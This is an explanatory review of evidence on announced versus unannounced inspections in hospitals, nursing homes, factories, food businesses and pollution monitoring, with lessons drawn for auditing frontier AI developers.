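From 2010, a Danish institute accredited the country's public hospitals by sending surveyors to check them against national standards on dates the hospitals knew in advance. Doctors complained that preparing for a survey took time away from patients, and critics suspected that the surveyors saw an "arranged reality". The institute wanted to know whether to switch to unannounced surveys.

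Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017), in *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys*, randomly assigned 23 of Denmark's 30 public hospitals to surprise surveys (12 hospitals) or announced ones (11). A doctor and a nurse spent two days in each hospital and scored every department they visited on up to 113 indicators, such as whether staff identified patients correctly and reacted to test results in time. The surveyors graded most indicators on a four-point scale from consistent implementation to failure, and the researchers counted only the top grade as compliance.

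The surveyors gave the top grade in 96.0% of their ratings on surprise visits and 96.5% on announced ones. After adjusting for the mix of indicators, Ehlers and colleagues estimated that the share was 0.6 percentage points lower on surprise visits, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.5 points lower to 1.3 points higher. They also found no clear difference on six standards critical to patient safety. On two more, including the treatment of cardiac arrest, every hospital got full marks.

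The researchers had expected 5% of ratings to fall short with notice and 10% without it. A gap that large is very unlikely given the results, but a smaller one is still possible and might matter. Only 3.5% of ratings fell short on announced visits, so if the rate were 2.5 percentage points higher without notice, surveyors would report about 70% more failures.

The trial could show only whether unannounced surveys detect more than announced ones. *Unannounced or announced periodic hospital surveys* (Simonsen, Olesen and colleagues, 2015) reports that, to keep the unannounced visits a surprise, the researchers gave all 23 hospitals a date for a meeting with their management. This meeting normally comes straight after a survey, so every hospital believed it knew when the surveyors would arrive. The surveyors came about three months early to the 12 hospitals in the unannounced group.

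This was a fair way to compare what surveyors see on the day. But both groups entered the trial with the same expectation, so neither had more reason than the other to keep up its standards between visits. To measure deterrence, the researchers would have had to tell some hospitals that a survey could come at any time, and then observe their work on days without one. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety* that the Danish researchers did not examine safety culture. Scanlan's team is now studying it in Australia, where short-notice assessments have been compulsory since July 2023.

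The hospitals also had little to gain by preparing, because the researchers had agreed that the results would be kept from the public and would not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew their survey date may have chosen not to prepare. Accreditation was unpopular with staff, and the government abolished it in 2015, according to *Attitudes towards accreditation among hospital employees in Denmark* (2017). An announced survey will look much like a surprise one if nobody prepares for it, so the trial is weak evidence about window-dressing by an organisation that could lose money or permission to operate.

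By contrast, Simonsen and colleagues report that an Australian pilot found lower ratings in short-notice surveys than in the most recent announced ones. But the pilot's researchers did not assign notice at random, so something else may have changed between the two surveys.

The Danish surveyors reported having enough time, records and staff on their unannounced visits, and hospital employees reacted well to them. Surprise visits are easier in hospitals than in most workplaces, because a ward always has someone on duty who can answer questions about the patients.

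### Who pays the auditor, and how certain the audit is

Two other well-known trials kept surprise out of it, but they help to put notice in proportion.

Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this for about half of 473 plants. For this treatment group, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements (back-checking). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how accurate their reports were.

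Under the old arrangement, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. Under the new one, they were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers achieved this deterrent effect by changing the auditors' incentives rather than how much notice plants received.

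The trial tested random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the bonus for accuracy as a package, so its results don't show how much each contributed. They still matter for any scheme in which a frontier AI developer commissions its own audit, as Illinois's SB 315 requires. An auditor who hopes to be hired again may overlook a problem on a surprise visit as readily as on an announced one. Back-checking could carry over to AI fairly directly, with a second team rerunning a sample of the tests that the auditor had accepted.

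In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied a different question, whether the promise of an audit reduces missing spending. More than 600 Indonesian villages were about to build roads with public money, and the usual chance of a government audit was about 4%. Before building began, Olken told a randomly chosen group of villages that auditors would certainly check their project. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated what the materials and labour should have cost, and compared this with what each village claimed to have spent. The promise of an audit reduced the missing share of spending by about eight percentage points.

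These villages had plenty of notice, and the audits still worked. A likely reason is that roads last. A village that has skimped on stone can't add it for the audit and remove it afterwards, so knowing about the audit gives it a reason to build properly from the start. Economic models predict the same when an auditor can rely on complete and lasting records. But Olken compared villages that were certain to be audited with villages that had a low chance of it, and did not test whether audits work better or worse when the date is known. Some of the dishonesty also changed form, as village officials who expected an audit gave more of the paid work to their relatives.

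### Fish stalls, hospitals and AI companies

Chilean inspectors made repeated unannounced visits over a month, backed by a substantial fine, and mystery shoppers measured what happened between visits. In Denmark, surveyors made one unannounced visit to each hospital, which faced no consequences, and the results were based on what the surveyors themselves saw. Given these differences, it is quite possible for surprise to deter many violations in Chile and detect almost no additional ones in Denmark.

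The effect of notice probably also depended on the kind of breach. A stallholder can move a box of fish into a cooler in seconds, but a hospital that has been slow to act on test results would need weeks to train staff and change routines, so managers who knew the audit date might still have made little progress by then.

The Danish trial also had no equivalent of a mystery shopper to check independently what the surveyors missed. If hospital staff had fallen short on 12% of the indicators and surveyors had noticed a third of the failures, roughly as the Chilean inspectors did, they would have reported 96% compliance with or without notice. There is no evidence that Danish hospitals were this bad, but the trial could not rule it out.

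A frontier AI developer is organised more like a hospital than a fish stall, with many teams, professional staff and a lot of records. Its incentives may be closer to the stallholder's, since it can gain from a shortcut and lose money over a bad audit. Some of its breaches, such as missing second signatures, can also be reversed as easily as a stallholder can move a box of fish.

A developer would probably learn faster than the stallholders, who had to work out the inspectors' habits one visit at a time. A large company has lawyers who negotiate the terms of an audit and read them closely, so it might find a loophole like frozen hake before the first visit. For example, if auditors were known to be lenient about models in limited preview, a developer could keep the "preview" label on a model that thousands of people were using. Random audit dates don't close this kind of loophole, so the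 auditor has to change what counts as a breach.

News of inspections may also spread between companies. In uninspected Chilean markets within ten kilometres of an inspected one, about 4% of stallholders hid or froze their hake. Frontier developers hire one another's staff and may use the same auditors, so what one company learns from an audit could soon help the others.

The Chilean method suits public AI products well. A tester with an ordinary customer account can check on any day, without the developer knowing, whether a model still refuses dangerous requests. This would show whether the filters work when no audit is due. But a tester posing as a customer cannot see the developer's internal work. To learn whether staff read a monitoring system's alerts in an ordinary week, an auditor needs trustworthy logs or employees who are willing to talk.

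The 19-point effect in Chile is not a reliable estimate for AI developers. The direction of the effect seems more likely to transfer than its size, and only to breaches that staff can stop and restart quickly. A direct test would be hard to arrange because there are fewer frontier AI developers than the 106 circuits in the Chilean trial or the 23 hospitals in the Danish one.

A trial inside one developer may be more practical. An embedded evaluator could pick teams at random, give half of them two weeks' notice of a check, and check the others without notice. To measure window-dressing, the evaluator would compare how often each team obtained its second signatures in those two weeks and in the month before. To measure deterrence, the evaluator would have to keep each team on the same kind of schedule for several months and measure compliance in the weeks between checks. Because teams talk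 to each other, some would hear about unannounced checks beforehand.

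## What inspection records show about behaviour between visits

Regulators keep records of thousands of inspections, so researchers can study the effects of advance notice without organising a trial. But an inspector sees whether a firm complies on the day of the visit and usually knows little about other days. To learn what happens between visits, researchers also need measurements taken throughout the year. For this, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026) used the payroll records of US nursing homes in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*.

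### Unannounced visits with a yearly rhythm

Nearly all US nursing homes take money from the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, and in return they must accept unannounced inspections by the state. Inspectors have to visit each home at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. A team of up to five people spends about five days in the home, interviewing residents and staff and checking for more than 200 possible violations. The results count most in the star rating the government publishes for each home. A home that leaves violations uncorrected for six months can lose its public contracts.

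Nursing homes don't know the exact date of their next inspection, but they can estimate roughly when it will come. About 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one. The chance of an inspection in any given week is close to zero for about the first 35 weeks, then climbs to roughly 10% a week for homes still waiting. Gandhi and colleagues plotted the same rate for eight other kinds of inspection, including those of New York restaurants, mines and drug factories. In every case, the time since the last visit was a good predictor of whether the next one was near.

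Since homes must report the daily shifts of all their care staff, the researchers could follow staffing from 2017 to 2019, including the many weeks when no inspector was there. They combined seven staffing measures with two measures of care, the shares of residents not receiving antipsychotic drugs and not under physical restraint. A technique called factor analysis turned these into one weekly index of effort. It treats each measure as

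measure = loading × effort + noise

and estimates effort from what the measures have in common. A loading near 1 means that a measure follows effort closely. Total staff hours per resident had a loading of 0.99 and weekend hours 0.89, but the drug measure had only 0.29 and the restraint measure almost none. The index is therefore mostly a measure of staffing.

Gandhi and colleagues then compared each home's effort in every week of the cycle with its own effort 30 weeks after an inspection, and adjusted for changes that affected all homes in the same calendar week. The pattern they found therefore can't be explained by some homes always having plenty of staff or by national holidays.

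### How effort and survival move over the cycle

Nursing homes' effort jumps during an inspection, as they bring in extra staff. It then declines over about 20 weeks, while inspectors may still return to check that the home has corrected its violations. It stays flat in the middle of the cycle and climbs again as the next inspection becomes likely. Patients' chances of surviving the next four weeks follow the same U shape.

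The swings are small for any one resident. Shortly before an inspection is due, staffing is only about two minutes per resident per day higher than in mid-cycle, and the effort index is roughly 0.15 standard deviations higher. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that mortality is 5.4% lower when effort is one standard deviation higher, so a rise of 0.15 would correspond to a fall of about 0.8%, or about three fewer deaths in four weeks for every 10,000 patients. Across the country's nursing homes, that difference adds up to hundreds of deaths a year.

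Tip-offs don't seem to explain the pattern. The researchers obtained the actual start dates of inspections through a freedom of information request and found that staffing rose on the first day, not before. The published dates are when inspections ended, so anyone who relied on them would see staffing rise several days before the published date and might suspect a leak. Staffing also fell as soon as the last follow-up visit ended, and homes in states with shorter inspection cycles raised their effort faster.

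The inspectors' own reports show this cycle only faintly, and it would be easy to miss without the payroll data. When a home had gone ten weeks longer without an inspection, inspectors found about 0.1 fewer violations.

The link between effort and survival is less certain than the staffing pattern. If homes admitted healthier patients as an inspection approached, survival would rise without any improvement in care. Gandhi and colleagues therefore predicted each patient's survival from age, diagnoses and other facts recorded before admission, and found that the predictions hardly changed over the inspection cycle. They got similar results when they used only where patients lived, not which home they chose. A hidden change in patients' health is still possible, but it would have to be nearly unrelated to what their medical records show. The pattern also held when they followed patients for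 up to a year, so the extra effort apparently did more than delay deaths by a few weeks.

### From observed cycles to simulated schedules

The staffing cycle and the deaths were observed under existing inspection schedules. No state inspects its nursing homes at a constant hazard rate, with the same chance of inspection each day regardless of how long ago the last one was, so the effects of such a schedule have to be estimated with a model.

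The most important observation behind the model is that effort rises quickly as the risk of inspection goes from zero to low, and more slowly after that. In an invented example, a home makes no extra effort when the weekly chance of a visit is zero, 7 units when it is 2%, and 10 units when it is 4%. If the chance is zero for half the year and 4% for the other half, effort averages 5 units. A steady 2% chance requires about the same number of visits and produces an average of 7 units.

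In the model of Gandhi and colleagues, a home decides each week how much effort to make, weighing the cost against a better result if inspectors come. Each additional unit of effort costs more than the last, and sudden changes in staffing are expensive. Inspectors' findings depend on accumulated effort, which the researchers estimate as

accumulated effort = 0.75 × this week's effort + 0.25 × last week's accumulated effort

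The two most recent weeks therefore account for about 94% of the effort an inspection detects, which gives a home good reason to wait.

The model also tracks what the regulator knows. A home's underlying quality drifts, and half of any departure from its usual level is estimated to disappear in about 13 weeks, so inspection results go out of date quickly. On the researchers' information scale, 100% means the regulator knows a home's current quality exactly. All the figures in the table are simulated, and the lives saved are relative to no inspections.

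| Timing and number of inspections | Lives saved a year | Lives saved per 1,000 inspections | Regulator's information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current timing | 886 | 57 | 56.3% |
| Unpredictable | 978 | 63 | 54.8% |
| Fully predictable | 771 | 50 | 56.3% |
| Current timing, 25% more inspections | 1,112 | 57 | 58.9% |
| Unpredictable, 25% more inspections | 1,225 | 63 | 56.8% |

With the same number of inspections, unpredictable timing increases the lives saved by 10%, about as much as carrying out 10% more inspections. It reduces the regulator's information by 2.7%, because some homes go a long time without a visit. Fully predictable timing reduces the lives saved by 12.9% and leaves the information almost unchanged. The direction of these effects agrees with the theory of Varas and colleagues, in which random visits are better for encouraging effort and fixed dates are better for gathering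 information.

The 2.7% figure may understate the importance of the lost information. Gandhi and colleagues assume that the regulator knows each home's long-run quality, which alone gives it 46.7% on their scale. How recently inspectors visited accounts for only the other 9.6 points, and unpredictable timing removes 1.5 of those, or about 16%. A young AI developer has no long record, so people who want to know about it would depend more on a recent audit.

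The estimates of lives saved are also less precise than they look. The 95% confidence interval for the gain from unpredictable timing runs only from 88 to 96 lives. It reflects uncertainty about the model's parameters but apparently not about the link between effort and survival, which could be about 30% stronger or weaker than estimated, and it can't reflect the chance that the model itself is wrong. The Harris School of Public Policy's (2026) summary of an earlier version gave 850.6 lives saved under the current system and a gain of about 12% from unpredictable timing. The percentage gain is probably more reliable than the number of lives, because it compares two schedules using the same link between effort and survival.

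In the simulation, even fully predictable inspections save 87% as many lives as the current system, but this figure depends partly on how expensive it is for a nursing home to change its staffing quickly. An AI developer can resume second signatures at almost no expense, so a known inspection date might do considerably more harm there, which is another reason not to apply the nursing-home percentages to AI developers.

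### Food counters that can see the inspector coming

Some food businesses in Los Angeles County can guess the timing of an inspection more precisely than nursing homes can, to the hour rather than the season. Health inspectors arrive without notice one to three times a year. Many hotels, grocery stores and food courts contain several separately inspected food businesses, and an inspector often checks more than one on the same day. Once the inspector starts on the first, the others may hear about it and get ready.

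Makofske (2018), in *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance*, used this as a natural experiment. He studied 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses in shared buildings, from October 2015 to March 2018. Each business had at least one inspection on a day when the inspector visited only them, and at least one on a day when the inspector also visited a neighbour. He compared each business with itself, so a badly run kitchen couldn't distort the result by always being inspected alone.

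Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on days when only one business had an inspection than on shared days, when more than one did. They found 16.3% more of the most serious violations, or about one more for every 36 inspections. These figures probably understate the effect of advance warning, because the first business inspected on a shared day gets none. The Los Angeles records don't show which business was first, so Makofske had to count it with those that might have been warned.

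He also considered whether inspectors made a business their only visit of the day because its last inspection had gone badly, but controlling for the previous score did not weaken the result. Inspectors may also look less carefully when they visit several businesses in a day, and the Los Angeles data can't rule this out.

In Las Vegas, inspectors often check several food businesses in a casino, hotel or shopping mall during one visit. Makofske's *Spoiled Food and Spoiled Surprises* found that businesses did worse when they were inspected first. This is consistent with later businesses treating the first inspection as a warning and preparing for their own, although inspectors who miss more violations as they tire would produce a similar pattern.

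If warning is the explanation, an hour or so is enough for kitchen staff to hide some violations, for example by wiping a counter or throwing out old food. An auditor at an AI developer who questions one team on Monday and another on Wednesday gives the second team two days' notice. If the audit concerns something staff can fix quickly, it would be better to collect both teams' records at the start.

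### While the inspectors are in the building

An unannounced inspection is no longer a surprise once the inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017), in *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals*, studied what happens from that point. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, sends surveyors without notice every 18 to 36 months, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*. A bad result can damage a hospital's reputation or end its accreditation.

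Barnett and colleagues studied Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012, comparing about 245,000 admitted during survey weeks with 1.46 million admitted in the three weeks before or after. Within 30 days, 7.03% of the survey-week patients died, compared with 7.21% of the others. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the gap to 0.12 percentage points, or about one death in every 830 admissions.

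The 95% confidence interval for the fall in mortality runs from 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points, so the effect may be tiny. But when the researchers assigned the surveys to random dates 1,000 times, the fall was larger for the real dates than for 99.5% of the random sets. In major teaching hospitals the adjusted fall was 0.38 points (0.03 to 0.74). Mortality rose again after the surveys.

It is unclear what the staff did differently. Patients stayed about as long as usual, and neither the rate of a common hospital infection nor two measures of patient safety changed significantly. In Harvard Chan School's *Patients’ chance of dying decreases during hospital inspections*, Barnett compares the staff to drivers who slow down when they see a police car. He presents this as a belief, which the data neither confirm nor refute.

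An auditor probably learns the most about how an organisation normally works in the first hours of a surprise visit. Nursing homes kept extra staff on for about four days after inspectors arrived, roughly the length of the inspection. An auditor who stays a week at an AI developer could learn more about ordinary practice from the previous month's records than from watching people work late in the week.

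An embedded evaluator, who never leaves, might make the improvement last, or staff might get used to the evaluator and return to their old habits. Hospital surveys are too short to show which is more likely.

### Polluting when nobody is measuring

Outdoor air monitoring in the United States is close to a fully announced inspection. To save money, many sites measure particle pollution only one day in six, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes a calendar of those days each year. Counties that exceed the legal limit face costly restrictions on factories and may lose federal highway funding.

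Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study air pollution at sites monitored one day in six. The satellite measured how particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight. Over 13 years, the air around these sites contained 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends.

The six-day schedule makes the comparison unusually convincing because weather and traffic follow the seasons and the seven-day week, and there is no obvious reason for either to change every sixth day. Zou found no gap around sites that measured every day, and the gap disappeared where the monitor had been retired.

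The gap was largest when the incentive was strongest. It was more than 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, but almost zero after a spell of clean air. Polluters seem to have cut back on monitored days without moving the pollution to other days. Local governments may have helped coordinate this. In a sample of 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public warning, asking people to pollute less, on days when the monitors were running.

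An AI developer might behave similarly if it expected to fail an audit. If so, evidence from a quiet year, when its safety team had plenty of time, could understate how much the developer would prepare for an audit during a rushed release.

An organisation that runs its own monitoring equipment can switch it off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 air monitors for strategic shutdowns and identified 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of suspicious monitors. An AI developer could likewise switch off its own logging, so an auditor should treat an unexplained gap in the logs as a finding.

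### Is preparing for an announced audit useful in itself?

Preparing for an announced audit can mislead the inspector, but it can also lead to real improvements, which supporters of announced audits sometimes treat as the main benefit of giving notice.

Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015), in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*, followed a 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi for four years, starting a year before an accreditation survey in December 2009. The hospital knew the survey was coming. Every month, reviewers checked a random 24% of patient records against 27 measures, such as whether staff had assessed a patient's pain or completed a consent form.

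Twenty of the 27 measures rose in the year before the survey. Thirteen of these increases were statistically significant, though the abstract describes all 20 as significant. Average compliance dropped soon after the surveyors left, then levelled off for three years at about 90%, which was 20 percentage points higher than at the start of 2009.

The drop in compliance after the survey may be smaller than the statistics suggest. Devkaran and O'Farrell fitted a straight line to each measure's results before the survey and estimated how far later results fell below it. For anaesthesia consent forms, the line starts at 55% and rises five points a month, reaching 115% by the time of the survey, so the estimated fall of 15 points only brings it back to 100%. Their graph of average compliance does show a drop, but the estimates for individual measures exaggerate it.

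The lasting gain is also hard to interpret. The study had no comparison hospital, so the improvement may have had other causes. The accreditor returns every three years, so the hospital would have been preparing for its next survey around the end of 2012, when the data stop. Most of the averaged measures track whether staff completed an assessment or a form, and the hospital's death rate didn't change significantly.

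Research elsewhere is mixed. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a review, counts 15 studies that found better results for patients and five that did not. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* used comparison hospitals and found no significant overall improvement. Both papers concern accreditation as a whole. Unlike the Danish trial, the Abu Dhabi study had no unannounced surveys to compare with announced ones, so the gain may have come from adopting the standards rather than from knowing the date. Devkaran and O'Farrell recommend unannounced surveys because the hospital struggled to maintain its improvement afterwards.

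Still, the claim that preparation is useful seems partly right. A hospital that writes a surgical checklist and trains its staff to use it still has the checklist after the surveyors leave, while a nursing home that adds carers to the rota for a few weeks loses the benefit when those carers go. An AI developer preparing for its first audit might build a proper system for recording release decisions, which would be worth having even if the motive was to pass. By the fifth audit the system would already exist, and much of the remaining preparation could be last-minute tidying. The case for generous notice is therefore probably strongest for a developer's early audits.

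### What an AI developer's records would have to show

Repeating the nursing home study at AI developers would first require a daily measure of safety effort, such as the time staff take to read a monitoring alert, the share of test reports with a second signature, or the hours spent on safety testing. There appears to be no such measure that is comparable across companies. Every nursing home has to report its staff hours in the same form, but one developer may count an alert as read when an engineer opens it, and another when a program sorts it.

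More activity also doesn't always mean more safety. A developer might spend fewer hours reading alerts because its staff became careless or because it built a better filter. Gandhi and colleagues were able to check their effort index against patient deaths, but serious AI incidents are too rare for a similar check, and many lesser ones may never become public.

Confounding would be another problem, because developers tend to do a lot of safety testing just before a release. If audits also come before releases, effort would rise before each audit and fall afterwards even if the audits had no effect on it. The nursing home researchers could separate the inspection cycle from the calendar because thousands of homes were at different points in the cycle in any given week. That would be harder with frontier developers, because there are few of them and they often release models in response to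 one another.

Small changes would be hard to detect with so few companies. Suppose a developer's weekly effort varied randomly and rose by 0.15 standard deviations before audits, as in the nursing homes. A researcher comparing the ten weeks before each audit with ten quiet weeks would need about 70 audits to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With annual audits at 12 companies, that would take almost six years. If the rise were three times as large, eight audits would be enough. Even one year of trustworthy daily logs from those companies could therefore reveal strong window-dressing.

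## Rules on notice in workplace, medicine, medical device and hospital inspection

The experience of regulators in many industries shows that unannounced inspections are feasible in settings as different as an Idaho plumbing firm and an Indian drug factory. It also shows how inspectors dealt with locked doors, absent managers and visa rules. This experience is much weaker evidence that surprise improves safety. A regulator that changes its notice rule often changes its budget or its choice of sites at about the same time, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the old rule.

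### No warning for American employers

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects American workplaces under a 1970 law that bans advance notice. According to OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, the ban exists because employers could quickly change or disguise many of the conditions the law covers. For example, a worker can bolt a missing guard back onto a machine in minutes.

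Anyone who gives an employer advance notice of a workplace safety inspection without permission risks a fine of up to $1,000, six months in prison, or both. U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor* sets the same maximum prison term, but a maximum fine of $10,000, for an employer's first conviction for a wilful safety violation that causes an employee's death. The threat is probably weaker than these penalties suggest, because only the Justice Department can bring criminal charges under the workplace safety law, and National Law Review reports that few cases lead to charges.

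OSHA's *Advance notice of inspections*, the regulation that applies the ban, allows notice in four situations. An inspector can warn an employer of an imminent danger so that the employer can remove it at once. OSHA can also give notice if a visit must happen after hours or needs special preparation, or if particular people must be there. Finally, the head of the local office can allow notice whenever it would make the inspection more effective, as in a complicated investigation of a death.

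An exception that broad could easily make advance notice routine, so OSHA restricts how its offices use it. The head of the office must approve the notice, and the case file must record the reasons. Except in emergencies and other unusual cases, the employer gets no more than 24 hours' notice. The employer must then promptly tell the employees' representative or risk a penalty.

OSHA considers an employer to have advance notice when an office agrees on a specific date or time with them. A general indication that an inspection may happen usually doesn't count. A regulator of AI developers could likewise tell every developer to expect a visit this year but make it an offence to reveal which week.

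The ban has applied since OSHA began inspecting, so there is no earlier period of routine notice to compare it with.

### When the employer refuses entry

On 11 September 1975, an OSHA inspector visited Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho, and asked to see the working areas. Nobody had complained about the company; it had come up in OSHA's selection process. Its president, Ferrol Barlow, asked for a search warrant. The inspector didn't have one, so Barlow refused to let him past the customer area. OSHA obtained a court order and presented it on 5 January 1976, but Barlow refused again, having known for 116 days that OSHA wanted to inspect.

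The dispute led to *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to three that OSHA needs a warrant or its equivalent to inspect a business whose owner refuses entry. The government had argued that this requirement would destroy the advantage of surprise, because an owner could fix violations while the inspector got the warrant. The majority expected most owners to let inspectors in without one. If an owner refused, it said, the inspector could get an ex parte warrant, which a judge issues without hearing from the employer, and return without notice.

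An employer who turns an inspector away doesn't know the date of the next visit, but can still be fairly sure one will come soon. OSHA can avoid giving this warning by getting a warrant before the first visit, which its *Obtaining Warrants on an Ex Parte Basis and Prior to Attempting Entry* (1980) expressly allows. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, suggests doing so when the employer has a history of refusing, or when the site is so far from the office that a refusal would waste a long journey.

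OSHA can get a warrant without suspecting a violation if it shows that it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect. The justices worried that inspectors in the field would otherwise have almost unlimited discretion over whom to search and when. A random draw would seem to meet this concern well, because nobody can use it to harass a particular company.

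The warrant also tells the employer the scope of the search, so even when an inspection is a surprise, the employer learns its limits when the inspector arrives. The U.S. Supreme Court considered these limits especially important for documents, and rejected OSHA's claim that it could examine a wide range of company records without a warrant. This part of the ruling may be especially relevant to AI developers, where much of the evidence consists of logs, messages and sign-offs.

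As an exception to the general rule, inspectors may not need a warrant in industries such as firearms and liquor, where dealers accept close government supervision when they enter the business. Three years after *Barlow's*, the U.S. Supreme Court extended this reasoning to stone quarries under the mine safety law. It held that the exception depends on how pervasive and regular the regulation is, so even fairly new regulation can qualify. American AI developers do not yet face regulation of that kind, so a federal AI inspectorate would probably need a warrant whenever a developer refused entry. A new law with detailed rules and regular inspections could change this.

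### Twelve weeks' warning for foreign drug factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspects domestic and foreign factories that make drugs for the American market. For years it almost always inspected domestic factories unannounced but gave foreign ones up to 12 weeks' notice, according to *Drug Safety* (2022), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The more lenient practice covered most of the industry, because by March 2021, 73% of the registered plants making active ingredients for American drugs were abroad, as were 52% of those making finished drugs.

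FDA investigators told GAO that notice made it harder to see how a factory ran from day to day. They also often relied on translators supplied by the factory, so the company could still influence what investigators learned during the inspection.

FDA habitually gave foreign factories advance notice of inspections. Hogan Lovells' *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities* points out that neither the drug law nor FDA's own regulations required this. But investigators needed visas and hotels, and FDA involved the factories in arranging them.

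From January 2014 to August 2015, FDA tried giving factories in India one business day's notice or less. American officials already in the country arranged the travel. The experiment showed that very short notice was workable, but FDA ended it, partly because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for judging the results. As a result of the experiment, FDA stopped asking factories to help with travel, but for years afterwards it didn't systematically record which foreign inspections were unannounced. It added a database field for this in June 2020, when the pandemic had stopped almost all foreign inspections.

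FDA began a second pilot of unannounced inspections in India in March 2022. Congress then set aside $10 million to expand it (Eglovitch, *Omnibus spending bill expands FDA’s unannounced foreign inspections pilot*, 2023). Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA ordered to ramp up unannounced foreign inspections* reports that FDA must tell Congress what obstacles it met and how many of the unannounced inspections it would otherwise have announced.

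This time FDA planned the evaluation in advance, with measurable objectives and a method for assessing them. It finished evaluating the first phase in April 2023. GAO was satisfied with the design, but its published update does not include the pilot's findings, so its approval doesn't show whether surprise visits caught more violations.

On 6 May 2025, FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections at foreign factories, including those making food and medical devices. Commissioner Martin Makary called the old practice a "double standard" that favoured foreign firms. Eglovitch and Mezher reported in *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order* (2025) that the decision followed an order from President Trump. FDA also said it would clarify its policy that investigators refuse lodging and transport from the companies they inspect.

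In its announcement, FDA said it had found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms received advance notice of inspections. This comparison doesn't show how many problems the notice helped firms hide, because foreign factories may have had more problems to begin with, or FDA may have chosen riskier ones to visit.

The practice has since changed quickly, at least in India. News India Times' *US Regulator Steps Up Surprise Inspections At Indian Drugmakers* reports that 87% of FDA's audits there were unannounced in the latest fiscal year, up from 47% the year before. The figures come second-hand from an FDA official's remarks. The exact period is unclear because the article ends the fiscal year on 31 March, while FDA's own ends in September.

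The results are harder to interpret. The table uses the counts in Rediff's *Indian pharma companies see sharp drop in adverse USFDA findings in 2025* (2026).

| Result of FDA inspections at Indian drug plants | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No objectionable conditions | 158 (56%) | 109 (51%) |
| Deficiencies the firm should correct voluntarily | 106 (37%) | 92 (43%) |
| Serious violations that may lead to official action | 20 (7%) | 11 (5%) |
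| All inspections | 284 | 212 |

The number of serious cases almost halved, but FDA also made a quarter fewer inspections. As a share of inspections, serious cases fell only from 7.0% to 5.2%, which could easily be due to chance. The share of inspections that found any deficiency rose from 44% to 49%, which could also be due to chance. An analyst quoted by Rediff suggested that the weakest plants had already dropped out and that FDA had shifted its focus to more complex products.

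Even without those changes, the table couldn't separate detection from deterrence, which would pull the figures in opposite directions. Tossing a coin before each inspection to decide whether to give notice would have been better, because it would at least have measured detection. With 284 inspections in a year, this method would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if about 18% of surprise visits produced serious findings, compared with 7% of announced visits. Detecting a smaller difference would require inspections over several years or in more countries.

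### The breast implant maker and its certifier

Government inspectors can rely on warrants or, in the FDA's case, on control of access to the American market. Private auditors have neither, but European medical device law offers one way to give them access.

In the European Union, manufacturers hire and pay the private organisations, called notified bodies, that certify many medical devices. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. PIP filled many of its implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants.

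According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), TÜV made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected the company's business records or ordered tests of the implants. The court held that the law then in force did not generally require notified bodies to visit unannounced, inspect business records or test devices, although they had to investigate if they had evidence that a device might break the rules.

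Notice gave PIP time to clear away the industrial silicone before each visit. But an audit that compared purchases with production might have exposed the fraud even on a known date. Suppose a company makes 100,000 implants with 300 grams of gel in each, which requires 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices showed only ten tonnes of the approved gel, an auditor would have reason to ask what was in the other implants, whether or not the visit was announced. The company could forge the invoices, but the auditor could check them with the supplier. At an AI developer, an auditor could similarly check whether the computing time used matches the safety tests the developer says it ran.

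The European Commission responded in Recommendation 2013/473/EU by asking notified bodies to make unannounced visits at least once every three years, and more often for high-risk devices. Two auditors should spend at least a day on site and check a recently made device, preferably one taken from the production line. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 made unannounced audits a legal duty but set the minimum at once every five years. The notified body must schedule these audits at random and keep the schedule secret from the manufacturer. It also carries out ordinary surveillance audits at least once a year.

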